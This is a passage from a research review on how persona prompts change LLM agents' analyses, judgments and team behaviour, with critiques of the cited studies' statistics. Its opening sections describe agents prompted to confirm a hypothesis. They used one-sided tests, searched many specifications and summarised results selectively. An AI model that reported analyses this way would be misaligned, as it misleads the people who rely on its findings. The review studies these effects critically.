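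On every dataset, agents with the strong confirmation-seeking persona supported the hypothesis in a larger share of runs than agents with the negative persona. The gap was 34 percentage points on the election survey and 66 on the programming trial. Results from the negative and positive personas differed modestly, and on the red-card and programming data, their p-values were hard to tell apart from those of the standard persona.

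Most of the 34 to 66 points therefore came from instructions about how to analyse the data. The confirmation-seeking prompts instruct the agent to use one-sided tests, try many transformations and subgroups, and leave out unfavourable checks.

Beliefs may still have had some effect. Each persona had about 120 usable runs on each dataset. With samples of that size, two personas that each support the hypothesis about half the time could differ by up to 13 percentage points by chance, so a real effect of 5 or 10 points would be easy to miss.

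The audit removed more than half of the confirmation-seeking runs, which narrowed but did not close the gap between personas. The reviewers in the immigration study found no such difference between personas. One likely reason is that the auditor here read the whole transcript, including the code and intermediate results, so it could see an agent searching for a favourable model. The confirmation-seeking agents were also told to search much more aggressively.

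Alizadeh and colleagues found that telling agents to seek support for a hypothesis can change their conclusions while barely changing their estimates. They had Claude Code and Codex test whether immigration reduces support for social policy, using the same survey programme as the human teams, with 20 runs per condition. One prompt told the agents to try different defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Under that prompt, Claude Code concluded that the hypothesis was supported in 18 runs, compared with 2 under the ordinary prompt. The share of its estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 19% to 26%, which could be chance. Most of the change seems to have come from how it summarised the results. Under the ordinary prompt, it more often set a rule in advance for what would count as support. Codex changed much less, from 3 supportive conclusions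 to 5.

None of these datasets has a known right answer, so it is hard to tell when a shift in the conclusion is an error. Allen and Peterson solved this by generating data on hospital mergers with the true effects built in. They tested 14 language models and found that hints about the desired result could move conclusions away from the truth. The models that were most accurate without hints were often the most easily swayed.

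### Why the studies disagree about belief alone

A stated belief clearly changed the results in one study, had a modest effect in another, and had no detectable effect in a third. In the third study, Alizadeh and colleagues gave agents one sentence expressing an anti-immigration belief. The studies differ in several ways.

| | Miao and colleagues | Bertran and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
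|---|---|---|---|
| Belief text | A paragraph for or against, with a reminder every round | A short passage for or against | One sentence, against only |
| Search | 100 models over ten rounds | Up to the agent | Up to the agent; on average 53 models in Claude Code and 18 in Codex |
| Result compared | The one estimate the agent chose | Verdict and p-value | Average of all estimates, and verdict |
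| Effect of belief | Clear on all four questions | Modest | None detected |

The first and third studies used the same survey programme, almost the same question, and the same agent software (Claude Code and Codex), though with different versions of the underlying models. Only one of them found an effect, so neither the subject nor the software can fully explain why the results differ. Bertran and colleagues ran their agents on other software and mostly older models, so software could still explain some of the difference in their case.

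The outcome measured could matter, because a belief can shift an estimate without changing a yes-or-no verdict, as when Z moves from −4 to −3 and the result stays significant. But the p-values would show such a shift, and on two of the three datasets in the second study they hardly differed between beliefs. The second study fixed the quantity to estimate, but that doesn't explain the difference between the studies either, since the immigration gap remained when Miao and colleagues did the same.

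Averaging explains part of the contrast with the third study. That study averaged the estimates from every model an agent fitted, so its averages can't show whether the agent would have picked a favourable estimate to report. But in the first study, even the averages differed by round 10, before any agent had picked a result. In the third study, the average estimate for both agents was −0.008 without the belief and −0.007 with it. The number of runs with a supportive verdict rose only slightly with the belief, from 2 to 5 out of 20 in Claude Code and from 3 to 4 in Codex.

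The number of rounds is a more likely explanation, and the logs from Miao and colleagues can be used to test it. Agents with opposing beliefs had nearly the same average results after one round, so a study that stopped there and averaged the models would have found almost no effect of belief. Planning one analysis and reporting it is similar to stopping after one round. Fitting many models doesn't seem to be enough to cause drift, since Claude Code fitted 53 per run in the third study without drifting. Drift may instead depend on repeatedly looking at results, recalling the belief and deciding what to try next.

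The requirement to log a hundred alternatives may also contribute to the gap, because it gives every agent a long list to choose from. The logs show how much the final choice added to the gap, but not whether agents would have searched as widely without the requirement, since every agent had it.

These data can't test whether the strength of the belief text matters. The immigration personas were told to trust their own judgment about which findings were credible, whereas the positive persona in the second study was told to stick to sound practice and be open about how strong the evidence was. That difference could easily matter. But the negative persona was told to expect to disconfirm the hypothesis unless the data overwhelmingly compelled it otherwise, which is a fairly strong belief. A direct test would run both sets of wording for one round and for ten, with and without the reminder.

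Until someone runs that test, the best guess is that a belief has a small effect on any single decision and a larger one when an agent makes many decisions in a row and is reminded of the belief each time. That would reconcile most of the results, but the three studies also differ in many other ways.

### The m-value

If an agent can choose from a hundred defensible results, a reader needs to know how unusual the reported one is. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, which measures how often a different reasonable analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme. A p-value doesn't measure this because it is calculated for a single analysis. It measures how often chance variation in the data would produce a result at least as extreme if there were no effect.

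To estimate it, they collect the results of many analyses by agents and compute

m = 2 × min(L, H)

where L is the share of those results at or below the reported one and H is the share at or above it. As in a two-sided p-value, the doubling allows for extreme results in either direction.

Suppose a team reports Z = −4 (a p-value of about 0.00006), and 4 of 200 analyses that agents ran on the same data gave a Z of −4 or lower. Then L is 0.02, H is at least 0.98, and m is 0.04. The team's result is highly significant, but few of the agents' analyses gave a Z that low. If 60 of the 200 had, m would be 0.60, and the result would be typical.

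For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues used the 4,392 models from their anti-immigration, pro-immigration and neutral agents. The middle 95% of these had Z statistics between −5.3 and 2.9, so defensible analyses ranged from a strongly negative effect to a significantly positive one. They then compared 897 estimates from the 42 human teams with this distribution. If the human estimates were random draws from it, 5% would have an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting by the human teams.

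That conclusion assumes that the agents' analyses are a fair sample of what the human teams could reasonably have done. If people use a wider range of methods than agents, more human results will fall in the tails even if nobody reports selectively. People may do so, since Gao and Xiao found that their agents explored a narrower range of methods than human teams did. About 20% of the human immigration estimates came from types of statistical model that the agents never used.

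The excess alone is weak evidence of selective reporting, because a modest difference in range could also produce it. If both sets of Z statistics followed bell curves with the same centre, and the human curve were 31% wider, 13.5% of human results would have an m-value below 0.05 with no selective reporting. This can't be the exact explanation, because it would also put about 5% of human results below 0.01, and only 1.8% were.

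The m-value also depends on the mix of agents. The reference set contained equal numbers of runs by anti-immigration, pro-immigration and neutral agents. With more anti-immigration agents, a negative result would be less unusual and its m-value would be higher. The 4,392 analyses amount to far fewer independent ones, because they came from only 60 runs and each agent built on its own earlier work. Miao and colleagues account for this by resampling whole runs when they estimate uncertainty.

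Rebuilding the reference set with Codex gave similar m-values, and 93% of the human results stayed on the same side of 0.05. The measure therefore doesn't depend much on which of these two agents produced the sample, although both could make the same mistakes. If most agents make the same mistake, a team that avoids it could get a low m-value for the better analysis.

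## How much do job titles, personality traits and demographic details change by themselves?

The agents in the immigration study read a paragraph of opinion and a reminder of it in every round. Many persona prompts contain much less, such as a job title, a few adjectives or a line of demographic facts. On average, prompts like these change how a model talks and describes itself much more than what it decides. Some of the largest exceptions come from details that should make no difference, such as a name or a nationality. Many individual answers can also change even when the average effect is small.

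### Traits, questionnaires and behaviour

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested two personas on 12 models, from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to GPT-4o. One persona was agreeable and the other had strong self-regulation, or self-control. They wrote each persona in three ways, using keywords for the trait. The models then filled in standard personality questionnaires and did one task per persona.

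Agreeable people tend to go along with others, so the task for the agreeable persona measured sycophancy. The model answered a moral dilemma that had no correct answer, then saw it again with a user's conflicting opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it switched sides. The task for the self-regulated persona was a card game that measured risk-taking. The player decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, gaining points for good cards and losing points for bad ones.

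Han and colleagues then tested how well each score revealed whether a model had the persona.

| Persona | Score | Coefficient, range over three wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Questionnaire: agreeableness | 3.6 to 4.4 |
| Agreeable | Behaviour: sycophancy | −0.05 to 0.32 |
| Self-regulated | Questionnaire: self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 |
| Self-regulated | Behaviour: risk-taking | −0.14 to 0.20 |

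These coefficients give the change in the log-odds that the model had the persona when the questionnaire score rises by one standard deviation. One coefficient for agreeableness was 3.95, which multiplies the odds by about 52 (e^3.95). One for sycophancy was 0.03, which raises the odds by only 3%.

The questionnaire result is less impressive than it looks, because a model can get a high score by repeating its persona text. That text consists of trait words, and the model is then asked whether similar words describe it.

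The personas also had some effect on behaviour. The largest sycophancy coefficient, 0.32, was statistically significant and corresponds to a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. In people, the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20, as Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. With a correlation of 0.20, someone one standard deviation above average in agreeableness would be only a fifth of a standard deviation above average in giving way to others. We should therefore expect modest effects even from a model that imitated people well. A bigger problem than the size of the effect on sycophancy is that it depended on how the researchers worded the persona.

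In this follow-up, Kocielnik and colleagues asked 11 models more specific questions, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular game rather than whether they saw themselves as cautious. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the answers correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average in tasks measuring risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty. Broad traits correlated with behaviour at no more than 0.07 in any of the three.

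When the questionnaire and the sycophancy test were in separate conversations, the link between the models' answers and their behaviour mostly disappeared, which suggests that the models had been acting on answers they could still see. Adding personas made the questionnaire answers more consistent across conversations but didn't make the models' behaviour match them. This matters to a developer who checks a persona by interviewing it before deployment, because the interview and the later work are separate conversations.

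Models also describe themselves poorly when they have no persona. In *AgentHabit* (2026), the behaviour that models picked as typical of themselves was their most common one on only 50.9% of the dimensions tested, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that self-reports predicted behaviour poorly even when the test scenarios closely matched the questions. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used traits derived from how models behave instead of human personality traits, but self-reports still correlated at only 0.09 on average with human ratings of the models' behaviour.

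Personality traits can change how agents reach a decision without making it more accurate. In *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (Borchers, Tajik and colleagues, 2025), agents labelled transcripts of online maths tutoring and discussed their disagreements. With four of the six models, groups of agents with different personalities, such as bold and empathetic, took longer to agree than groups with the same personality. Neither kind of group reliably improved accuracy, and in most conditions a single agent did at least as well as the group.

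Traits did change decisions in the surgical department, where the trait descriptions covered motives directly relevant to the choice, such as fear of blame.

### Demographic details and street scenes

A demographic profile gives a model even less guidance about what to do. In *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation* (2026), Da Silva, Minetto and colleagues built 24 personas from every combination of two genders, two income levels, two political leanings and three personalities. They ran 50 agents per persona on a small vision model, Qwen3-VL 8B. Each of the 1,200 agents rated 50 photographs of urban scenes on a five-point scale from negative (−2) to positive (+2).

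| Attribute | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Income | Low −0.32, high −0.04 |
| Personality | Pragmatic −0.25, analytical −0.21, empathetic −0.08 |
| Politics | Conservative −0.23, progressive −0.13 |
| Gender | Female −0.18, male −0.18 |

Income had the largest effect, a gap of 0.28 points on a scale four points wide. This gap could come from small shifts on many photographs or large shifts on a few. If every change were a jump from one end of the scale to the other, changing 7 ratings in 100 would be enough to produce it. Large jumps are plausible because the agents put 78% of their ratings at the two ends, compared with 35% for the human raters.

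Many of the study's 1,200 agents were near-copies of each other. Agents with the same persona differed only through slight randomness, and in a typical persona group 98% of them gave a photograph the same rating. The experiment is therefore closer to a test of 24 prompts on 50 photographs, and the tiny p-values (about 10⁻⁷⁷ for income) mostly come from counting near-copies as independent agents.

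Da Silva and colleagues also ran the model five times without a persona and took its most common rating of each photograph. They compared both sets of ratings with the human majority using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly applied labels. On the five-point scale, the model scored 0.43 without personas and 0.31 with them. When it only had to separate negative scenes from the rest, the scores were 0.86 and 0.81.

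The personas clearly didn't improve agreement with the human raters. They may have reduced it, but that is less certain because there were so few photographs that the margin of error on the persona scores is about 0.1. The baseline prompt told the model to be impartial and judge objectively, which may explain why the model used the ends of the scale less often with that prompt.

Agreement with the majority is a poor test of whether a persona represents a group, though it is a good test for someone who wants cheap labels. If low-income residents see a street differently from most raters, a persona that captured their view would score worse. Testing whether personas represent their groups would require ratings from people who match each persona.

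### The same test answers, different preferences

*Two-Faced Social Agents* (Suresh, 2025) tested the same 15 personas on maths questions and on questions about preferences, which have no correct answers. The personas were students from low-, middle- and high-income families, with details such as their parents' jobs, test preparation and hobbies. Three models answered 28 maths questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test, under three descriptions of the testing conditions. They also answered 16 preference questions, including some about attitudes to risk and how to spend a windfall.

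GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash got every maths question right, whichever student they played. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better as the poorer students (95%) than as the richer ones (91%). That gap could have been chance, but it reappeared in a larger run with 45 personas and 54 questions, where it was statistically significant. Real students show the opposite pattern. Suresh suggests that training against stereotypes may have caused the reversal, but the experiment doesn't test this.

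The preference answers varied much more. In all three models, students from different backgrounds differed in risk tolerance, patience, choice of college and spending, but not in retirement planning or health insurance. Suresh reports average effect sizes of 0.52 to 0.58, on measures that run from 0 to 1. These averages are inflated because there were so few personas. Even if 15 students in three groups picked at random among four options, the measure for unordered answers would typically be about 0.4. The statistically significant differences on particular questions are better evidence, and most of the preference differences also appeared in the larger run with Claude.

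Suresh describes the maths result as a collapse of the personas under cognitive load. A simpler reading is that the student profiles didn't specify which questions the model should get wrong. Many students from poor families can solve a given equation, so a model that solves it while playing one of them hasn't clearly broken character.

### Do expert roles make answers more accurate?

Developers often add an expert role hoping for better answers, but the evidence has been mixed from the start. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) cites work from 2023 and 2024 that reported gains, along with a 2024 test of 162 roles that found no reliable benefit.

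Their own tests covered six models. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest expert persona and 66.3% with the longest. On open-ended tasks, which a language model graded out of 10, the effect depended on the type of task. Long expert personas raised scores by 0.65 points for extracting information and 0.60 for science and engineering, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding and 0.10 for maths.

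Hu and colleagues propose that a persona helps with format and tone but interferes with recalling facts. This fits the fall on MMLU, but it fits the open-ended scores less well, because reasoning improved while maths got worse. They also tested models trained on the reasoning of a stronger model. Nearly any persona improved their scores on reasoning, coding and science, whether or not its expertise matched the task, so the extra text seems to have mattered more than the role in those models.

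Luz de Araujo and colleagues found expert roles less harmful. Depending on the model and type of expert, accuracy stayed the same or improved in 78% to 100% of their 27 tasks. But one of the nine models, Gemma-2-27B, did significantly worse in 22% of tasks when it played a narrow specialist, twice as many as it improved on. Each step from broad to focused to niche expert raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points on average, and each extra level of schooling raised it by 0.7.

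Prompt length might explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used one-line roles such as "You are an expert in biology", and Hu and colleagues found that longer personas lowered MMLU scores more than shorter ones did. The studies also used different models and tasks, so this is only a guess.

### Names and favourite colours

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tested names and favourite colours, and some of these irrelevant details reduced accuracy by almost 30 points. The worst name or the worst colour significantly hurt performance in 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model.

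These figures describe worst cases. The drop of almost 30 points is the most extreme of 4,374 comparisons with the baseline, covering nine models, 27 tasks, and 18 names and colours. Picking the worst of 12 names can also make a name look harmful by chance. If names had no effect and each had an independent 2.5% chance of looking significantly harmful, at least one would do so in 26% of tasks (1 − 0.975¹²).

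Names and colours also lowered accuracy on average across models and tasks, so selection doesn't explain everything. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones by default. Telling a model to ignore irrelevant attributes, or having it answer first and adopt the persona afterwards, helped only the largest models, with at least 70 billion parameters.

### Three specialists on a tumour board

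Stifini and colleagues make the clearest claim that a job title changes language but not decisions. They gave GPT-5 the roles of three cancer specialists and had it make recommendations for patients with cancers of the digestive system. A real tumour board, a meeting of several kinds of specialist, had already decided how to treat these patients. Reviewers sorted the model's recommendations into nine categories, such as surgery, drug treatment or further tests.

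The role was obvious from the wording. Depending on the role, 94% to 99% of answers contained content typical of the specialty. The surgeon and the medical oncologist each agreed with the board in 84 cases and the radiation oncologist in 78, but the differences were not statistically significant. The model also didn't stay within its role, and as a surgeon it recommended treatments from another specialty in 61% of cases.

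Most of the 28 cases on which the roles disagreed involved a few types of cancer. The count for each type follows from the average disagreement scores that Stifini and colleagues report, because with three roles and 20 patients per type, only one set of counts fits those averages.

| Cancer | Patients on whom the roles disagreed, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Liver and bile ducts | 10 |
| Bowel | 8 |
| Stomach | 6 |
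| Pancreas | 2 |
| Oesophagus | 2 |

For half the patients with liver or bile duct cancer, at least one role recommended a different category of treatment. For oesophageal cancer, the roles rarely differed, and the recommendations from every version of the prompt matched the board's in at least 95% of cases.

As in the chess study, there were no repeated runs for comparison, so the job titles may not have caused these splits. If three runs of the same surgeon persona would also have split on 28 patients, the job title had no visible effect on decisions, whereas a split on only five would mean it had a substantial effect.

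The lack of significant differences in agreement with the board is also weak evidence that the versions of the prompt perform alike. In 14 of the 15 comparisons between versions, the study had at most a 41% chance of detecting a difference of the size it observed. Stifini and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the versions do perform alike. They may be right, but low power can't support that conclusion.

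Another version of the prompt asked GPT-5 to write out all three specialists' reasoning separately before settling on a joint recommendation. The specialists' texts became far more distinct. The role accounted for more than half of the variation along the main dimensions of a numerical representation of the text, up from 5%. Agreement with the board was 82%, about the same as before. A reader who judged the independence of three experts by how differently they wrote would have been misled. (A bare job title is also a much thinner persona than one modelled on a real expert's past decisions.)

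### Identities that change what agents do

Most of the tests so far involve a single answer. An irrelevant detail has more chances to affect an agent that takes many steps. In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, Cao, Sun and Yue (2025) assigned agents 23 identities, covering gender, race or origin, religion and profession, and tested them on five kinds of task. The largest changes came in a card game that rewards planning. This table shows the scores for race and origin, in percent.

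| Model | No persona | Black | White | Asian | From Africa | From Europe | From America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.2 | 70.9 | 66.7 | 67.0 | 70.6 | 70.1 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.2 | 65.6 | 77.0 | 47.8 | 45.0 | 58.7 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 61.7 | 45.8 | 37.9 | 57.9 | 45.5 | 52.0 | 49.6 |

Scores fell in 17 of the 18 combinations. The largest fall was 26.2 points, when DeepSeek-V3 played someone from Africa. Every agent with a persona first read a short exchange in which a user assigned the role and the assistant agreed to help. The baseline left out this exchange, and the study had no placebo exchange without an identity, so some of the general decline could come from the extra conversation rather than the identities.

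That explanation can't account for the differences between identities, because they all came with the same exchange. DeepSeek-V3 scored 77% as a White player and 45% as a player from Africa. Cao and colleagues attribute such gaps to human stereotypes, but the pattern is too inconsistent to make that convincing. The White persona raised DeepSeek-V3's score but gave Qwen3 its worst result. Cao and colleagues also report no confidence intervals, so it is hard to tell how much the scores would vary if the same agent played again.

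Effects on the other tasks were smaller, with some scores rising and others falling. DeepSeek-V3 scored 4 to 6 points higher on household tasks with five of the six racial and geographic identities. Those scores move in steps of 2 points, which suggests there were about 50 tasks, so the gains amount to two or three extra successes. In database queries and computer commands, most changes were within 5 points.

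An agent's identity can also affect other agents' decisions. Li, Liu and Feng (2025), in *From Single to Societal*, paired an agent that had a gender or racial label with one that had none. They wrote the opening arguments in advance, so only the label varied. The next table shows how often, in percent, the labelled agent changed the other's mind about a social or political claim.

| Model | No label | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
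|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.9 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 76.3 | 78.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.3 | 34.6 | 47.5 | 40.2 | 42.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.4 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 79.2 | 79.4 |

In GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, most of the gap between speakers labelled White and those with other labels arises because the other labels make the same argument more persuasive. Li and colleagues conclude that the models trust White speakers less, but the White label lowered persuasiveness by only 1.5 to 3.7 points compared with no label.

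These differences had little to do with competence. On graduate-level science questions, Gemini's accuracy when working alone varied by 2.2 points between gender labels, but the rate at which another agent adopted its answer varied by 10.8 points. DeepSeek-V3 was an exception. Its accuracy was similar for every gender label, but differed by 18 points on average from its accuracy without a label. The instruction to mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities", which could lead a model to guess what a woman or a man would know, doesn't seem to fully explain this gap. Racial labels came with the same instruction and changed DeepSeek-V3's accuracy by only 4.3 points.

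On one science question, Gemini played a man who started with a wrong answer and a woman who started with the correct one. The pair settled on the woman's answer. When the researchers swapped the gender labels and kept the answers, the pair again settled on the woman's answer, even though it was now wrong.

### What an average near zero can hide

In that example, the label determined the outcome both times, but its average effect on accuracy was zero because it helped once and hurt once. Gains and losses can also cancel across a whole benchmark, as in content moderation. If a persona corrects 50 wrong answers in a test of 1,000 questions and makes 50 right ones wrong, accuracy stays the same even though a tenth of the answers are different.

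GPT-5 agreed with the tumour board in 84 of 100 cases both as a surgeon and as a medical oncologist. The two personas could have agreed with the board on the same 84 patients, or on as few as 68 of the same patients. Only comparing their recommendations patient by patient can show how many they shared. Averages over subjects can also hide differences. An expert persona added 0.65 points for extracting information and took away 0.65 for coding, so the two effects cancelled out.

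Another reason for a null result is that the task has one clear answer, so a persona can shift the model's scores without changing its decision. Suppose a persona lowers an option's score by one point relative to its only rival. If the two options were level, the probability of choosing that option falls from 50% to 27%. If it was six points ahead, the same shift lowers the probability from 99.8% to 99.3%, a drop that a test with 100 questions would probably miss.

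GPT-5's perfect maths scores are therefore weak evidence that its personas had no influence. Similarly, the tumour-board roles rarely disagreed about oesophageal cancer, where the model nearly always matched the board. In the surgical cases where traits changed the decision, the options were much more evenly balanced.

A better test would first run each case several times without a persona, then compare personas on the cases where the model's decisions vary. Because those decisions vary even without a persona, the test would need several answers per persona, and many of these studies collected only one.

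## Do the differences persist when the task, the wording or the model changes?

When a persona's text clearly points to an action the agent can take, the resulting difference in decisions usually keeps its direction when the task, wording or model changes. The size of the difference often changes a great deal, and rankings of similar personas are much less reliable.

### Three kinds of stability

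Suppose a bold surgeon persona operates on 60% of patients and a cautious one on 40%. After a researcher rewords both prompts, the rates rise to 80% and 50%. The bold surgeon still operates more often, so the direction of the difference is stable, but at least 20 in every 100 of its patients now get a different decision. If a third, methodical surgeon goes from 58% to 82%, the ranking changes too, because it now operates more often than the bold one.

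Different users need different kinds of stability. A hospital that acts on an agent's decision needs the agent to make the same choice each time. A researcher who studies how caution affects decisions about surgery only needs the effect to stay in the same direction. A developer who tests forty personas and keeps the best one needs the ranking to hold in the final product.

### One investigation, three stories

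Wang and colleagues wrote one investigation game with three stories, to change the task without changing its decisions. A student on a tropical island investigates a disease outbreak, a support engineer troubleshoots a company's computer system, and a detective works on a crime in a Victorian mansion. Each version has the same four stages, in which the agent categorises the problem, identifies it, traces its source and resolves it. The agent can read documents, talk to characters, run tests or move between six locations.

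Ten personas played seven scenarios of each game three times on each of three models, for 1,890 sessions in all. The table shows how the agents used their actions, as a range across the three models. The remaining actions were moves.

| Action | Disease | Computer fault | Crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 21–27% | 52–63% | 36–46% |
| Talking | 29–39% | 6–8% | 14–21% |
| Testing | 3–6% | 4–7% | 14–19% |

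For these three actions, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation as the persona did. The only exception among the four actions was moving in LLaMA-3.1-70B, where the persona explained 25% of the variation and the story 21%. *Measure what Matters* (2025) found a similar imbalance in situational judgment tests, which describe a situation and ask what to do. The scenario explained 39% of the variation in responses and the persona less than 4%.

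Personas explained small shares of the variance, but they still made a large difference within a story. Success rates in a single game ranged from 0% for some personas to 100% for others.

The story's influence didn't always help the agents. Agents that read more in the computer game succeeded more often, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.35. But GPT-4o did worse in the disease game when it talked more (−0.29), and gpt-oss-120b did worse in the crime game when it tested more (−0.25). Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents follow stereotypes about each field instead of adapting to the task. The correlations don't fully establish this, since an agent that is already failing may keep talking because it is stuck.

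The story's influence doesn't depend on the words "read" or "talk" in the menu. It did not weaken when codes such as "ACTION_ALPHA" replaced the action names, and GPT-4o's share of talk actions in the disease game rose from 31% to 52%.

The story also gave the agent a role as a student, an engineer or a detective. Wang and colleagues deliberately left occupational roles out of their persona texts to study personality, but the task instructions reintroduced them. Some of the effect they attribute to the story could therefore come from the role. Testing the engineer role in the disease outbreak story would separate the two. The games' contents also differ slightly, with five characters in the computer game and seven in the others, but this difference is too small to explain why agents talked roughly 80% less.

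### Recognising a persona in another story

Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to identify personas from their behaviour in one game, then tested it on another game. It was right 10.4% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. They take this as evidence that a persona's influence is mostly confined to one story.

The classifier's mistakes suggest that its accuracy is a poor measure of how much the personas differ. In four of the six tests, it labeled between 71% and 97% of all sessions as the same persona, the one that prefers to learn through conversation. Each persona played a tenth of the sessions, so a classifier that always gave the same answer would be right 10% of the time, even if the personas differed greatly.

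The most extreme case came when the classifier moved from the computer game to the disease game, where it labelled 97% of sessions as the conversational persona. Agents rarely talk in the computer game, so frequent talking is a good sign of that persona there, but almost all agents talk in the disease game. The classifier could therefore have mislabelled sessions even if the personas remained just as different. Talking can't explain every error, though, because the same label also dominated when the classifier moved from the disease game to the computer game.

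The Behavioral Consistency Index, or BCI, avoids this problem by comparing each persona with the average for the same game. It uses 16 measures of behaviour, such as the share of actions spent reading and the number of locations visited. For each measure in each game, it computes

z = (b − μ) / σ

where b is the persona's average, μ is the average over all personas in that game, and σ is the standard deviation. The BCI is the mean correlation between the persona's 16 z-scores in each pair of games:

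BCI = [r(disease, computer) + r(disease, crime) + r(computer, crime)] / 3

In an invented example, a persona spends 40% of its actions talking in the disease game, where the average is 30% and the standard deviation is 5 points. In the computer game it spends 9%, where the average is 6% and the standard deviation is 1.5 points. The share falls by more than three-quarters, but z is +2 in both games because the persona is two standard deviations above the average in each. BCI is 1 when a persona departs from the average in the same pattern everywhere, 0 when the patterns are unrelated, and negative when they tend to reverse.

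The same persona text can produce a pattern of behaviour that carries over in one model but not in another. When the researchers shuffled the persona labels, 5% of the resulting scores were above 0.33. With the correct labels, at least five personas scored above 0.33 in LLaMA, and the conversational persona scored highest at 0.80. Only one persona did so in gpt-oss-120b, and none did in GPT-4o, where the highest score was 0.28. The confident, decisive persona scored 0.73 in LLaMA and −0.15 in gpt-oss-120b.

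Classification accuracy also doubled, to 21%, when the researchers kept only the five personas with the highest BCI. However, always guessing the same one of five equally common personas would give 20% accuracy, so the doubling is weak evidence that these personas are easier to recognise.

### Behavioural anchors

Wang and colleagues explain the portable personas by their behavioural anchors, which are measures on which a persona is more than 0.3 standard deviations from the average in the same direction in all three games. The number of anchors accounted for 65% of the variation in BCI across personas and models. This relationship is partly built in, because both numbers are calculated from the same z-scores, and a persona that differs from the average in the same direction across games on many measures will tend to have a high correlation between games.

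Rewording the persona is a better test. The conversational persona originally "strongly prefers learning through conversation and discussion", while the reworded version "values collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making". With GPT-4o, this change reduced the BCI from 0.22 to 0.01.

The percentage overstates the result, because even the original score was below the 0.33 threshold and there was little consistency to lose. Besides removing action words, the rewrite weakened "strongly prefers" to "values" and used vocabulary so obscure that a person might struggle to act on it. A plain sentence about valuing other people's views would have been a fairer comparison.

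With the original text, the persona talked more than average in every game, by 0.31, 0.88 and 0.72 standard deviations. With the rewrite, it still talked more than average in every game, but only by 0.12, 0.34 and 0.15 standard deviations, a drop of 61% to 79%.

Wang and colleagues repeated the test with a persona that wants to examine every available resource once. Its BCI fell from 0.86 to 0.37, a 57% drop from a much higher starting point. This drop would be stronger support, but the same persona has a BCI of about zero in the study's main GPT-4o results, and Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

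A persona probably carries over to new settings better if its wording names an action. But the original conversational persona was already close to a rule of conduct, because every stage of the game included a reminder to "start with conversations to get oriented".

The number of action words in a persona isn't enough to predict its portability. The quick, intuitive persona had none and ranked second on BCI, perhaps because an agent can move on early in any game. The persona that covers every resource had four and ranked ninth. Those words referred to all the actions, so they didn't favour any.

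GPT-4o's choices still varied with the game's story when it was given direct orders. Wang and colleagues told it to spend at least 60% of its actions on either reading, talking or testing. The requested action became more common in eight of nine combinations of order and game, but its share still differed by 17 to 27 percentage points between games. The exception was the order to test more in the crime game, which had no effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that testing was already saturated there, but GPT-4o spent only about 19% of its actions on tests. A shortage of things to test might be a better explanation.

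All three models are old by late-2026 standards, and all ten personas describe learning styles, such as reading carefully or trusting first impressions. A surgeon's fear of blame or an industrialist's interest in profit might transfer differently. The study is most informative about vague personality text, where we would expect a task's story to have the most influence.

### Coding, research and bargaining

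The three games are all investigations. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) compared more varied tasks. Teams of three agents wrote computer games, teams of five developed research ideas, and pairs bargained over the price of consumer products. In the main condition, every agent was given a personality that psychologists call low agreeableness, with a prompt describing it as "very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish" and in four similar ways.

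The persona changed how all four models communicated. In GPT-4o's coding teams, for example, acknowledgments of a teammate's contribution fell from 56% of classified remarks to 7%, while disagreements rose from none to 45%. The next table shows the persona's effect on the work. Milestones are steps towards a finished project, as judged by a language model. The last column gives the results for a milder description of the personality.

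| Work | Model | No persona | Low agreeableness | Milder wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, milestones | Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| | GPT-4o | 11.1 | 9.5 | 10.6 |
| | Grok-3 | 14.2 | 10.9 | 11.9 |
| | DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.1 | 8.8 | 8.2 |
| Research, milestones | Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.5 | 10.8 | 12.8 |
| | GPT-4o | 10.5 | 3.5 | 8.9 |
| | Grok-3 | 17.0 | 11.8 | 12.4 |
| | DeepSeek V3.1 | 9.8 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
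| Bargaining, deals reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% | 0% | 10% |
| | GPT-4o | 37% | 1% | 16% |
| | DeepSeek V3.1 | 18% | 0% | 7% |

(The paper also gives a baseline of 10.7 for DeepSeek's coding and 40% for Claude's bargaining.)

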